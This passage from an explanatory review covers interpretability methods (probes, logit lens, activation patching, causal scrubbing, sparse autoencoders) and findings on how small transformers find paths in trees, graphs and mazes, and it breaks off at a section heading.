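About a million parameters is a reasonable starting size for small graphs. Extra width did not make the graph task easier to learn, and it increases the compute needed for every later analysis. Longer inputs increase it even more, because the method the graph-search team used to reconstruct its models' computation needs a number of forward passes that grows with the square of the input length. If a small model fails, smaller graphs, better data and longer training are worth trying before a wider network. A flat loss curve isn't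 a good reason to stop training early, since successful runs can also plateau for a long time.

Four seeds are too few to show that a network can't learn a task. If all four runs fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. If all of 14 runs fail, it could still be as high as 19%. Researchers should report how many runs succeeded and examine more than one of them, because different runs may learn different methods. Two of the models trained on balanced graphs seemed to differ in whether they searched forwards or backwards, although their training data also differed.

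Accuracy can also fall during training. One of Glass and colleagues' two TRM runs reached 94.0% on Maze-Hard but fell to 72.1% by the end of training, while the other finished at 93.8%. Saving checkpoints throughout training avoids losing the better model, and the choice of which one to keep should be based on a separate set of validation mazes.

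## Testing whether the model searches or uses shortcuts

Researchers start with behavioural tests because they are easy to run and rule out many shortcuts. These tests cannot identify which method the model uses, since filling in dead ends and comparing both branches give the same answers on every loop-free maze. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two methods apart.

### Scoring the model's paths

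Ivanitskiy and colleagues score each rollout (a complete path that the model generates one step at a time) on three measures. A rollout is exactly correct if it matches the shortest path. It is valid if it never passes through a wall, even if it doubles back. It reaches the target if its last cell is the exit. Their model trained on forkless mazes reached the target in 94.5% of 6×6 mazes with forks, but only 37.5% of its paths were valid and 24.2% were exactly correct. The model had learned where a path should end, but its paths often went through walls.

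A score also needs a baseline, such as a solver that follows corridors, never doubles back and guesses at forks. The route through the 5×5 maze from earlier sections has three two-way forks (S, A and B), so this solver gets the whole path right (1/2)³ = 12.5% of the time. The other 12 of the 15 steps involve no choice, so if the solver is given the correct path before each step, it gets an average of 12 + 3 × 1/2 = 13.5 steps right, or 90%. A model with 90% accuracy per step on this maze may therefore only be guessing at forks.

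Slightly better shortcuts score much higher. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that each solver chooses correctly.

| Solver | S | A | B | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at forks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Steps towards the exit, guesses if there is a tie | 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Checks two cells ahead, otherwise guesses | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Checks two cells ahead, otherwise steps towards the exit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

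The last solver always succeeds, even though fork A has a required look-ahead of *L* = 4. A good test set needs many forks where such shortcuts give the wrong answer, and researchers should report accuracy at those forks separately for each *L*. They should also leave out starts with only one open neighbour, because these inflate first-step accuracy.

On unfamiliar 7×7 mazes, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' best model still reached the exit in 98.4% of rollouts, but the share of valid paths fell to 29.7%, from 84.0% on 6×6 mazes. A model that can plan may still fail on unfamiliar mazes for other reasons. One of Spies and colleagues' models failed when a maze description was longer than those in training, because it had learned a separate vector for each position in the text. When the researchers added a connection by editing the model's activations instead of lengthening the text, the model used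 the new connection in 35% of cases.

Mazes with loops can show that a model relies on dead-end filling, as they did for DT-Net. Open fields without walls reverse the ranking of the baselines. Nearly every cell is a fork, so the guessing solver rarely takes a shortest route to a distant exit, while stepping towards the exit always works. A model can therefore succeed in an open field without searching, but failure suggests that it depends on corridors. Adding a U-shaped wall that opens towards the start traps a model that only steps towards the exit.

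### A pair of mazes for looking inside

Does a model at a fork represent the path beyond it and use that information to choose? Suppose the model has written the path from S to A and must now go left to (0,1) or down to (1,2). In the altered maze below, one passage is in a different position.

```
 original         altered
###########     ###########
#....A..#.#     #....A..#.#
#.###.#.#.#     #.###.#.#.#
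#...#.#S..#     #...#.#S..#
#####.#####     #.###.#####
#....B#E..#     #.#..B#E..#
#.###.###.#     #.###.###.#
#.#.....#.#     #.#.....#.#
#.#######.#     #.#######.#
#.........#     #.........#
###########     ###########
```

The correct choice at A is down in the original maze and left in the altered one. The mazes differ at the fourth step along each branch. A model that examines only the first three steps must treat both mazes alike, so it will get one of them wrong. A model that steps towards the exit will also get one wrong, because it will go down in both. The two routes are equally long, and the text descriptions differ in a single connection.

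### Probes

A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *h* is one of the model's vectors, here the one for A after some layer. Researchers keep the model fixed and train *W* and *b* on many mazes to predict a fact about the path, such as which cell it will reach three steps later. The right answer is (2,1) in the original maze and (1,0) in the altered one.

High probe accuracy shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on a task with models trained on a control version where the probed feature did not help. Probes found the feature about equally well in both. A maze researcher could make the same comparison by training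 a second model on random walks, where planning does not help.

The probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the fact. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be recognising individual words. In the maze, if the corridor down leads only to B, two steps beyond A, a probe might appear to find B when the vector contains only the model's decision to go down. To rule this out, researchers can test the probe on mazes where the next step is the same but the later path differs.

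A powerful probe could even solve the maze itself, since the maze description contains everything needed to work out the route. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. Using a simple probe reduces this risk. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds another safeguard for plans on grids by having its probe predict every step at once, so the probe cannot work out later steps from its own earlier predictions.

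Probe accuracy means little without a baseline. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' test for walls, each cell had four probes, one per side. On a 6×6 grid, 24 of the 144 probes concern the outer boundary and can score 100% by always predicting a wall. One baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a probe for a future move reached 92% accuracy on Leela's network and 15% on an untrained copy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews another check, the control task. It assigns labels at random, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing them. If the probe also does well on these labels, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the network represents.

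### Logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. At A, the lens could show at which layer (1,2) overtakes (0,1) in the original maze and whether the opposite happens in the altered one. This would help locate the decision but would not show how the model made it.

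The logit lens assumes that earlier layers store information in the same form as the last. The tuned lens drops this assumption by learning a correction for each layer. But Barez and colleagues explain that it may skip intermediate steps because it learns to match the final output. They also describe the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector affects the model's later outputs as well as its next one, so it might detect B before the model writes it.

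### Activation patching and ablation

To test whether the model uses information, researchers have to change its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on one maze, save an activation, and insert it at the same place during a run on the other maze. They can measure the effect with the logit difference, which here is the logit for (1,2) minus the logit for (0,1). If the model chooses correctly, this difference is positive in the original maze and negative in the altered maze.

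Patching the moved connection in an early layer reveals little, because that connection is the only difference between the two inputs. A better target is the semicolon after the connection between (1,2) and B, since both mazes contain that connection. If copying the semicolon's vector from the altered run makes the model go left, the vector must carry information about what lies beyond B. In a left-to-right model, the semicolon's vector can carry that information only if the moved connection comes earlier in the text.

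*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from the altered run into the original tests whether it is necessary for the original answer, while copying it from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer.

Suppose one attention head detects that the left branch is a dead end, another detects that the lower branch leads to the exit, and either fact is enough for the model to go down. Disrupting one head leaves the other working, so the test for necessity misses both. Restoring either head brings back the original answer, so the test for sufficiency finds both. If the model needs both facts, the necessity test finds both heads and the sufficiency test misses both. Other heads may also compensate for a disrupted one.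 Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, which would make the disrupted head look less than a third as important as it was.

A reason to prefer the logit difference to probability is that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that damages the model can also bring the logits of the right and wrong answers closer together, which may look like a partial return to the right answer. Checking each logit separately helps detect this.

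Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average value. It is simpler than patching but less specific. Removing a head's output at A might also remove information about which cell the model is in, and could produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that even patching experiments can lead to different conclusions depending on the metric and how the input is altered.

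Researchers can check that an effect is specific by intervening on comparable parts of the network. For each chess position, Jenner and colleagues compared the effect of patching a future move's square with the largest effect among 61 other squares, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average. They also selected altered positions that greatly changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. A maze researcher could similarly select pairs of original and altered mazes where the alteration changes the large model's choice but doesn't change the choice of a smaller model or a simple heuristic.

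### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what an activation represents. Brinkmann and colleagues used it on their tree model. In the maze, the hypothesis might be that a certain head's output at A carries only the direction of the branch that leads to the exit. The researcher replaces this output with the same head's output from another maze where the correct direction is also down. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should not make the predictions worse. The score, called the recovered loss, is

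$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacement, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss from giving every token the same probability. (These *L*s have nothing to do with required look-ahead.) A score of 100% means that the replacement did no harm.

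The recovered loss can be high even when the model can no longer choose the right path at forks. Suppose a model solves the 5×5 maze with almost no loss, and the replacement makes it guess at all three forks while it still follows corridors perfectly. Its loss is then ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at each fork and zero elsewhere, an average of 0.14 per step. Guessing among all 25 cells gives a loss of ln 25 ≈ 3.22, so the recovered loss against that baseline is 96%. Counting only the forks, it is still 78%. If the baseline is instead the solver that guesses at forks, the recovered loss is 0%. *interpretability science* likewise warns that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is better used to compare losses.

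### Sparse autoencoders

An intervention may also disturb features the researcher meant to leave alone. Spies and colleagues found that one of their models represented each connection with two features, one specific to that connection and one shared by all semicolons. Changing the activations along a direction found by a probe would affect both features. They believe this is why earlier attempts to edit such models failed.

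A sparse autoencoder can separate such features without being told what to look for. It turns a vector *h* into a longer list of features *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function *f* typically sets negative values to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy *h′* and penalizes the total activity in *z*. Spies and colleagues used four times as many features as each vector had dimensions and checked that replacing the vectors with their copies did not affect the model's behaviour.

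In the running example, a researcher would look for a feature that is active at A when the route later passes through B, then switch it off and see whether the model still moves down. Finding the feature would show no more than a successful probe does, so the researcher also needs to switch it off.

An intervention experiment also needs a comparison with random features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) made this comparison in language models, using features from a related tool called a transcoder. Amplifying the features linked to planning improved performance, while amplifying random features did not. However, switching off random features sometimes harmed performance. An intervention that makes a model choose correctly is therefore more convincing than one that makes it fail, since almost any damage can cause failure.

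### Negative results and repeated runs

If a probe fails to find the path beyond A, the information may still be in another token's vector or in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained some models that solved mazes well even though linear probes could not recover the maze from their activations. The model might also represent whole corridors or the next fork instead of individual cells. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier probes predicted tokens a preset number of steps ahead. A probe for the cell three steps ahead could find nothing in a model that represents only the fork after next. Researchers can at least check that their method finds information the model must represent to solve the maze, such as the location of the exit.

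Jenner and colleagues trained their probe five times, which measures how much its accuracy varies. Spies and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on one of their models and found the same kind of representation. Neither kind of repetition replaces analysing several separately trained maze models, because those models may have learned different methods.

### A graded standard of evidence

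The tests support claims of different strength. The table applies each to fork A.

| Grade | What the researcher finds at A | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal map | The model represents the passages around A and beyond | It may only need the map to make legal steps |
| 2. Future steps represented | The model represents (2,1) before it leaves A | It may not use this information to choose |
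| 3. Future steps causally used | Changing the representation of the path beyond B changes the choice | It may follow a single line or fill in dead ends |
| 4. Several alternatives represented | The model represents where both branches lead | Only one of them may affect the choice |
| 5. Alternatives evaluated and selected | Changing the evaluation of either branch changes the choice as expected | The method may work only on familiar mazes |
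| 6. An algorithm that predicts failures | A written procedure predicts which new mazes the model will get wrong | The procedure may not be search |
| 7. A goal that can be swapped | Changing the represented exit makes the model head for the new one | The model may have no goal beyond the exit in its prompt |

Representing future steps (grade 2) is not enough even for look-ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the task needs no planning. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is". Similarly, a maze model might store (2,1) at A for later use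 but not use it in choosing to go down.

Grade 3 establishes look-ahead but not search, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model illustrates. Grade 4 doesn't establish search either, because a model could represent both branches but use only the lower one to decide.

Search in the sense used here begins at grade 5. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) lists four components of a search algorithm:

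- a representation of states, which in a maze are the cells;
- a model of which states each action leads to, given here by the passages;
- a rule for choosing which state to explore next;
- a way of evaluating the resulting plans and selecting one.

An internal map could supply a maze's cells and passages, but to show search, a researcher also has to find how the model extends candidate paths and selects among them. Signs that the model revises its plans also help. The checklist for planning agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes extending several partial plans in parallel and changing a plan when its route is blocked or worse than another.

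The last two grades test more than whether a model searches. Brinkmann and colleagues' explanation predicts that their six-layer model can climb at most five edges from the goal in one chain. For longer paths, it must rely on other mechanisms, including a heuristic that can choose the wrong branch. Such a specific explanation is much easier to refute than the general claim that a model plans. But an algorithm that isn't search can also predict a model's failures accurately, as dead-end filling did for DT-Net.

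Swapping the goal is the test most relevant to concerns about mesa-optimizers. It is a weak test in an ordinary maze because the exit is in the prompt, so a model that traces a path back from whatever exit it receives would also pass. A stronger test needs a goal that the model learned in training and that does not appear in the prompt, such as the secret set of target cells in the maze team's original plan.

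## What was found in trees and graphs

Researchers have worked out in some detail how two small transformers find paths. The one trained on trees starts at the goal and climbs towards the root. The other, trained on more general graphs, works out, for all vertices in parallel, which others each one can reach. Both models look several steps ahead, but it is less clear that either compares alternatives.

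### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a model on 150,000 random binary trees, in which a node has at most two children. Every tree had 16 nodes, and the goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The model had 1.2 million parameters and six layers with one attention head each, and it could attend only to earlier tokens. It reached 99.7% accuracy on 15,000 unseen trees. The training set covered a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

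The method is easiest to follow on a small tree with the root R:

```
    +-- K -- L -- M -- N
R --+
    +-- T -- U -- V -- W -- X -- Y -- Z
```

Suppose the goal is N. The prompt lists the edges, each as a parent followed by its child, and ends with the goal and the root. The last position therefore holds R, and the model has to predict K there:

1. In the first layer, the head copies each parent into the position of its child, so one position now holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal, N, to the last position.
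2. In the second layer, the head at the last position finds the edge whose child is N and copies the parent, M.
3. The next three layers repeat this step and add L, K and R.
4. The climb has now reached the current node, so the sixth head does not continue it. The model outputs K, the node just below R on the path it has collected.

For the next step, the model runs again and climbs from N to K.

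Results from linear probes support the first stage. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1. After the first layer, a probe at the child's position identified the full edge with an F1 of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. At the parent's position the score was 0.19, because the child comes later in the text. Another probe, at the last position, identified the goal with an F1 of 1.00, up from 0.03.

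The team tested the climb with causal scrubbing. If the third head only writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. Swapping outputs between such trees preserved close to 100% of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges, the furthest six layers can climb.

### Paths longer than five edges

A goal at Z is seven edges from the root. Layers two to six can add Y, X, W, V and U, but the model also needs T. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it also builds pieces of path at some positions in the edge list that hold nothing it still needs, such as commas, or parents it has already copied to their children. The model uses these positions, which the team calls register tokens, as working memory. Each starts from some node and climbs the tree from there, before the goal has appeared in the text.

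A register token that started from W would hold W, V, U and T after four layers. By then the last position would hold Z, Y, X and W. The two pieces overlap at W, so the model can join them in the remaining layers and reach T.

The starting node depends mainly on the token's position, not on the goal. For example, the climb at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless that node is a leaf or has not yet appeared. Many of these climbs are useless for a particular goal, but they run in parallel and need no extra layers.

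After layer four, a probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens with an F1 of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these paths, the team replaced the register tokens' vectors with those from another tree. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that, as the explanation implies. But the partial paths did not fully account for the model's prediction.

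Some of the rest comes from a shortcut in the last two layers. Their heads attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, which has different effects on different nodes:

- A leaf elsewhere in the tree is only ever a child, so its score falls.
- For a node in the middle of a branch, the two effects roughly cancel.
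- A child of the current node avoids the reduction, and its score rises if it has children of its own.

At a fork between a leaf and a longer branch, the model therefore favours the longer branch, which is correct unless the leaf is the goal. This preference doesn't help at R in the example, where both branches continue.

The shortcut works well on long paths because they leave few nodes for side branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, so a side branch can be at most two nodes long. If the branch is a single leaf, the required look-ahead *L* is 1, however far away the goal is. No tree of this size can have an *L* above 7, because the 15 nodes below the root must be split between at least two branches. High accuracy on long paths is therefore weak evidence that the model looks far ahead.

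### How well the explanation holds up

On paths longer than five edges, causal scrubbing still worked for the first four layers. Swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently choose wrong nodes, so those heads must do more than climb the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the test without swapping what these heads read from the register tokens and the children's positions, and the model kept most of its performance at every path length. This shows where the heads get their information, but it doesn't test how they join the partial paths, because it exempts that part of the computation.

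The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts were shuffled. Early observations suggested that the model handles other orders similarly but uses different register tokens.

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) repeated the experiment using the original code and data. They found that the code measured accuracy token by token, although the original paper describes an exact match of whole paths, and that the tree generator had a bias a model could exploit. They corrected both problems and changed the format so that each node has the same token whether it appears as a parent or a child. Their model got 99.9% of whole paths right, and they report that the original findings held. However, they relied on inspecting attention and decoding activations, which is weaker evidence than the original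 interventions. How the model merges its partial paths remains unexplained.

Their other experiments show that how well a model learns depends heavily on the direction in which it writes the path. A two-layer model trained to write paths from root to leaf reached only 54% accuracy after 50 passes through the data. When it wrote them from leaf to root, it reached 99.7% after two passes, because every step was then a simple lookup.

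Maltoni and Ferrara also tried training models to output only whether a leaf was reachable from the root. This failed unless the data contained a bias the model could exploit. They suggest that writing whole paths works as a curriculum, because the last steps of every path require climbing only an edge or two, and the model can build up to longer climbs from there. In Frydenlund's star-graph experiments, shorter versions of a problem likewise made the full one learnable.

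### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In a general graph, a vertex can have several parents, so there may be no single chain of parents to follow. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* examined the six-layer models described earlier, in which every token can attend to every other, and found evidence that the models merge sets of reachable vertices. This is the faster of the two methods compared in the discussion of depth.

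Take a chain of nine vertices, 1→2→3→…→9. This is the fastest way for the model to discover that 9 is reachable from 1:

| Layer | Vertex 1 copies from | Set it copies | Set now stored at vertex 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {2} | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 2 | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | 3 | {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 4 | 5 | {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9} |

The other vertices build their sets at the same time, so vertex 5 already has a large set available in layer four. Climbing one edge per layer would take nine layers. The sets can also be built backwards, so that each vertex stores the vertices that lead to it.

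### Recovering the algorithm from the network

To find out what the models compute, the team developed a method that reconstructs the computation for one input at a time:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations and attention weights.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the final token, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer enough, mark the weight as important.
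3. Do the same in the earlier layers, but also mark weights that affect the important attention in the last layer.
4. Find out why each important head attends where it does. Replace one vertex label in the input with an unused one, or erase one position signal, while keeping the earlier attention fixed. If the match between the two tokens changes, the head was using that piece of information.
5. Work upwards from the input, keeping only the attention that these pieces of information explain and that leads to the answer.

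Setting weights to a large value in step two catches an unusual case in which some tokens attended to everything except one other token, and the missing attention carried the information.

The team did not assume a particular algorithm in these steps, but then looked for path merging in the results. It counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every vertex on the correct path to the final token. The test used 2,000 new graphs, made up of 100 naive graphs and, for each *L* from 1 to 19, 100 balanced graphs.

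For the model trained on the full balanced distribution, path merging explained 92% to 99% of examples at every *L*. For an untrained model, it explained 5% of examples on naive graphs and at *L* = 1, and none elsewhere, so the method doesn't find path merging in every network.

However, it does find it in models that give wrong answers. The next table compares the percentage of examples explained with the percentage accuracy of the same models.

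| Training data | L | Explained by path merging | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 5 | 98 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 19 | 92 | 98 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 19 | 84 | 50 |
| Naive | 5 | 88 | 26 |

At *L* = 5, the model trained on naive graphs passed the test on 88% of examples but chose the right vertex on only 26%. Information about the whole path can apparently reach the final token even when the model chooses the wrong vertex. The "explained" figures are therefore good evidence that the models merge paths, but weaker evidence of how a successful model turns the merged sets into an answer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* acknowledges that its models may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time.

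The models do not merge as efficiently as they could. In the model trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69% and 86% of merges used the largest sets available at that layer. If vertex 3 in the chain had stored only {3, 4} when vertex 1 copied from it, vertex 1 would reach 4 in the third layer and at most 8 in the fourth, so it would need a fifth layer to reach 9. The models had more layers than they needed, so training put no pressure on them to make the largest merges. The model trained on *L* up to 12 failed at large *L*, which the team blames on this inefficient merging.

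### Similar circuits in newer experiments

Transformers also trace back from the goal in star graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On stars with two arms of five nodes, models trained to predict only the next token never did better than guessing, but models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with enough data.

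They then studied a simplified two-layer model on smaller stars, with only one node between the start and the goal. The first layer attends to the goal, and the second finds the node that leads to it. Predicting the extra token directly trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then use that information. Next-token training provides no separate signal for the first step. A standard eight-layer model trained on larger stars had qualitatively similar attention patterns.

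Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained an eight-layer model to name only the first node on the correct arm. They measured the share of attention to edges that went to the correct arm. In a star with *k* arms, equal attention would give each arm a share of 1/*k*. Models that solved stars with three or more arms gave the correct arm much more than this, which suggests that they traced it back from the goal. With two arms, a successful model divided its attention about equally. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may follow one arm forwards and choose the other if the first does not reach the goal. That would be closer to testing a candidate, but attention patterns alone can't confirm that the model does this.

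Training on pieces of one fixed graph can produce a different kind of circuit. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) found that a five-layer model combined the edges 4→5 and 5→7 when choosing the first step from 4 to 7. But the model had also memorized much of the larger graph its training examples came from. In a ten-node version, the model learned to find paths through the whole graph before it learned to use only the edges in the prompt.

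### Can training find the climbing rule?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to climb a tree if it writes down each step. At the current node *c*, the model's single attention head gives edge *j* the weight

$$\frac{\exp(y_j^\top B c)}{\sum_i \exp(y_i^\top B c)}$$

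where $y_j$ is the vector for the child in edge *j*, and *B* is a matrix that the model learns. Training makes $y_j^\top B c$ large when the child is the current node and keeps it small otherwise. The head then attends to the one edge that leads into the current node, and the model writes that edge's parent. With 15 edges, a score of 5 for the right edge and 0 for the others puts 91% of the attention on the right edge, and a score of 10 puts 99.9% there.

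To write the path from root to goal, the model first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it. This requires two attention heads, one to find the next node and one to track the direction and switch it at the root. Yang and colleagues prove that the heads learn these roles through gradient descent, and that the trained model also works on trees of other shapes if the node labels are familiar.

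The proof relies on a simplified setting. The input already joins each parent to its child, much of the network is fixed in advance, and the training trees all have the same regular shape. The proof explains how training could produce the lookup that Brinkmann and colleagues observed, but not how a deeper model learns to repeat that lookup across its layers without outputting intermediate steps, or how it learns to merge partial paths.

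### Are these algorithms search?

The two algorithms are similar, though they are described differently. The tree model joins partial paths from register tokens. This is a form of path merging, limited by the model's left-to-right attention.

| | Climbing from the goal | Merging reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trees | Graphs where vertices can have several parents |
| Attention | Earlier tokens only | All tokens |
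| Reach | One edge further per layer | Up to twice as far per layer |
| Paths explored | The goal's ancestors, plus pieces chosen without regard to the goal | All paths at once, within the model's range |
| Choice among alternatives | None during the climb | Possibly when choosing the first step |

The causal scrubbing results confirm that climbing is look-ahead, but it is not search, because there is never a choice of where to climb next. Ma and Sojoudi similarly argue that path-finding in trees largely lacks "the need for genuine search".

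Path merging is harder to classify, because it can be described as a calculation that contains no candidates. The graph can be written as a matrix *A*, with a 1 wherever an edge connects two vertices and along the diagonal. Ye and colleagues explain that each entry of $A^k$ counts the walks of *k* steps between two vertices, where a step may stay in place. An entry is therefore positive exactly when one vertex can reach the other within *k* edges. For the nine-vertex chain, squaring the matrix three times gives $A^8$, which covers the whole chain. Maltoni and Ferrara note that transformer layers could in principle work this way. The calculation does not depend on the start or the goal, and it does not extend or drop paths based on how promising they look.

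However, the model still has to use the sets to choose a first step. If it checks each neighbour of the start and picks one whose set contains the goal, it is testing several candidates and selecting among them. That would meet this definition of search, even though the model explores every branch in parallel. Ma and Sojoudi expect search in directed graphs to involve remembering visited vertices and backtracking from dead ends, but parallel exploration needs neither.

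The published figures do not show whether the model makes its final choice this way. One could test this directly by editing the set stored at a wrong neighbour so that the neighbour appears to lead to the goal, then checking whether the model switches to that neighbour. If the sets instead run backwards from the goal, the model may only need to look up which neighbour of the start is in the goal's set.

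The task also requires little evaluation, because any path to the goal counts as correct. If each edge had a weight and the model had to find the route with the lowest total weight, knowing which vertices are reachable would no longer be enough. The model would also have to compare the total weights of routes wherever they met.

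## What was found in mazes

Researchers have found a map of the maze inside several transformers and shown that two of the models use it. They know much less about how a model with such a map picks its route.

### The first two models

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied two models, nicknamed hallway and jirpy, in detail. Hallway has 1.2 million parameters in six layers and learned from 3 million forkless mazes. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters in 12 layers and learned from 5 million mazes of different sizes, with forks. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on 256 new 6×6 mazes of each type.

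| | Forkless, hallway | Forkless, jirpy | Depth-first, hallway | Depth-first, jirpy | With loops, hallway | With loops, jirpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the stored path | 38.3 | 38.7 | 24.2 | 82.4 | 24.2 | 70.7 |
| Never crosses a wall | 54.3 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 84.0 | 49.6 | 87.1 |
| Ends at the exit | 87.1 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| First step correct | 71.5 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 84.4 |
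| Random step before the exit correct | 97.3 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 99.2 | 84.4 | 97.3 |

On depth-first mazes, jirpy got the first step right 86.7% of the time and later steps 99.2% of the time. Most later steps just follow a corridor, so comparing whole paths is fairer. Jirpy failed to write the exact path in 17.6% of mazes, and wrong first steps can account for about three quarters of those failures (13.3 points). When the first step was right, jirpy got the rest of the path right about 95% of the time, including any later forks.

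Jirpy's accuracy stayed about the same on longer paths, but this is weak evidence of planning, because a solver that follows corridors and guesses at forks showed the same pattern. Hallway got only 38.3% of paths right even on the forkless mazes it trained on, while a solver that picked a direction at random and followed the corridor would get at least half of them right.

Both models often reached the exit by going through walls. In at least 15% of depth-first mazes, jirpy ended at the exit after crossing a wall, and it did this much more often on 7×7 mazes. Some of these paths ran into a dead end and then jumped to the exit. The training data may explain this, because every training path ends at the exit and none enters a dead end, so the data had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

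### Heads that follow a passage

To find the attention heads that matter for following a path, Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each head directly favours the correct next token:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p,c)} \mathrm{LN}(r_p)\cdot\left(E_c - \bar{E}_{\neq c}\right)$$

Here $r_p$ is the head's output for prompt *p*, and LN rescales it as the network would. $E_c$ is the vector for the correct next token *c*, $\bar{E}_{\neq c}$ is the average of the vectors for all other tokens, and *N* is the number of examples. The score misses heads that contribute only by passing information to later heads.

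One of the high-scoring heads, which the team calls an adjacency head, is in hallway's last layer and attends mainly to cells connected to the current cell by an open passage. In 200 examples, it attended only slightly to neighbouring cells behind walls. Another head in the same layer attends to earlier mentions of the current cell. A head near the start of the network attends to the marker at the end of the target, which may help a later head find the exit.

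A model could follow a corridor using only an adjacency head and a way to exclude the cell it just left. The head isn't enough to choose a branch at a fork, because every branch connects to the current cell. The team did not remove any of these heads to see whether the paths changed, so their role remains a hypothesis.

### A whole maze in one token

The token that opens the path is the last one in the prompt, so its vector can draw on the whole maze description. Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied their wall probes, one for each side of each cell, to that vector. In jirpy, the probes worked best at layer 2 of 12 and reconstructed the maze with more than 90% accuracy. Always giving the more common answer for each side would score about 65% in a 6×6 maze with no loops and every cell reachable.

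The map became harder to read in later layers. The tuned lens, which estimates what each layer would predict, suggests that jirpy starts to use connectivity at about the point where the map is clearest. After layer 2, jirpy's estimated predictions gave relatively more probability to connected neighbours than to cells that were adjacent on the grid but not connected.

The team also trained probes at different stages of jirpy's training. The map became readable during the same periods when the model's accuracy on new mazes rose most sharply. This resembles grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize after long training. A usable map may have caused the improvement, or both could have resulted from something else the model was learning, such as how to look up connections. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive but incomplete".

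Hallway never developed a clear map of this kind, so the adjacency head and the readable map come from different models. The study doesn't show that adjacency heads read the map.

### How later models build the map

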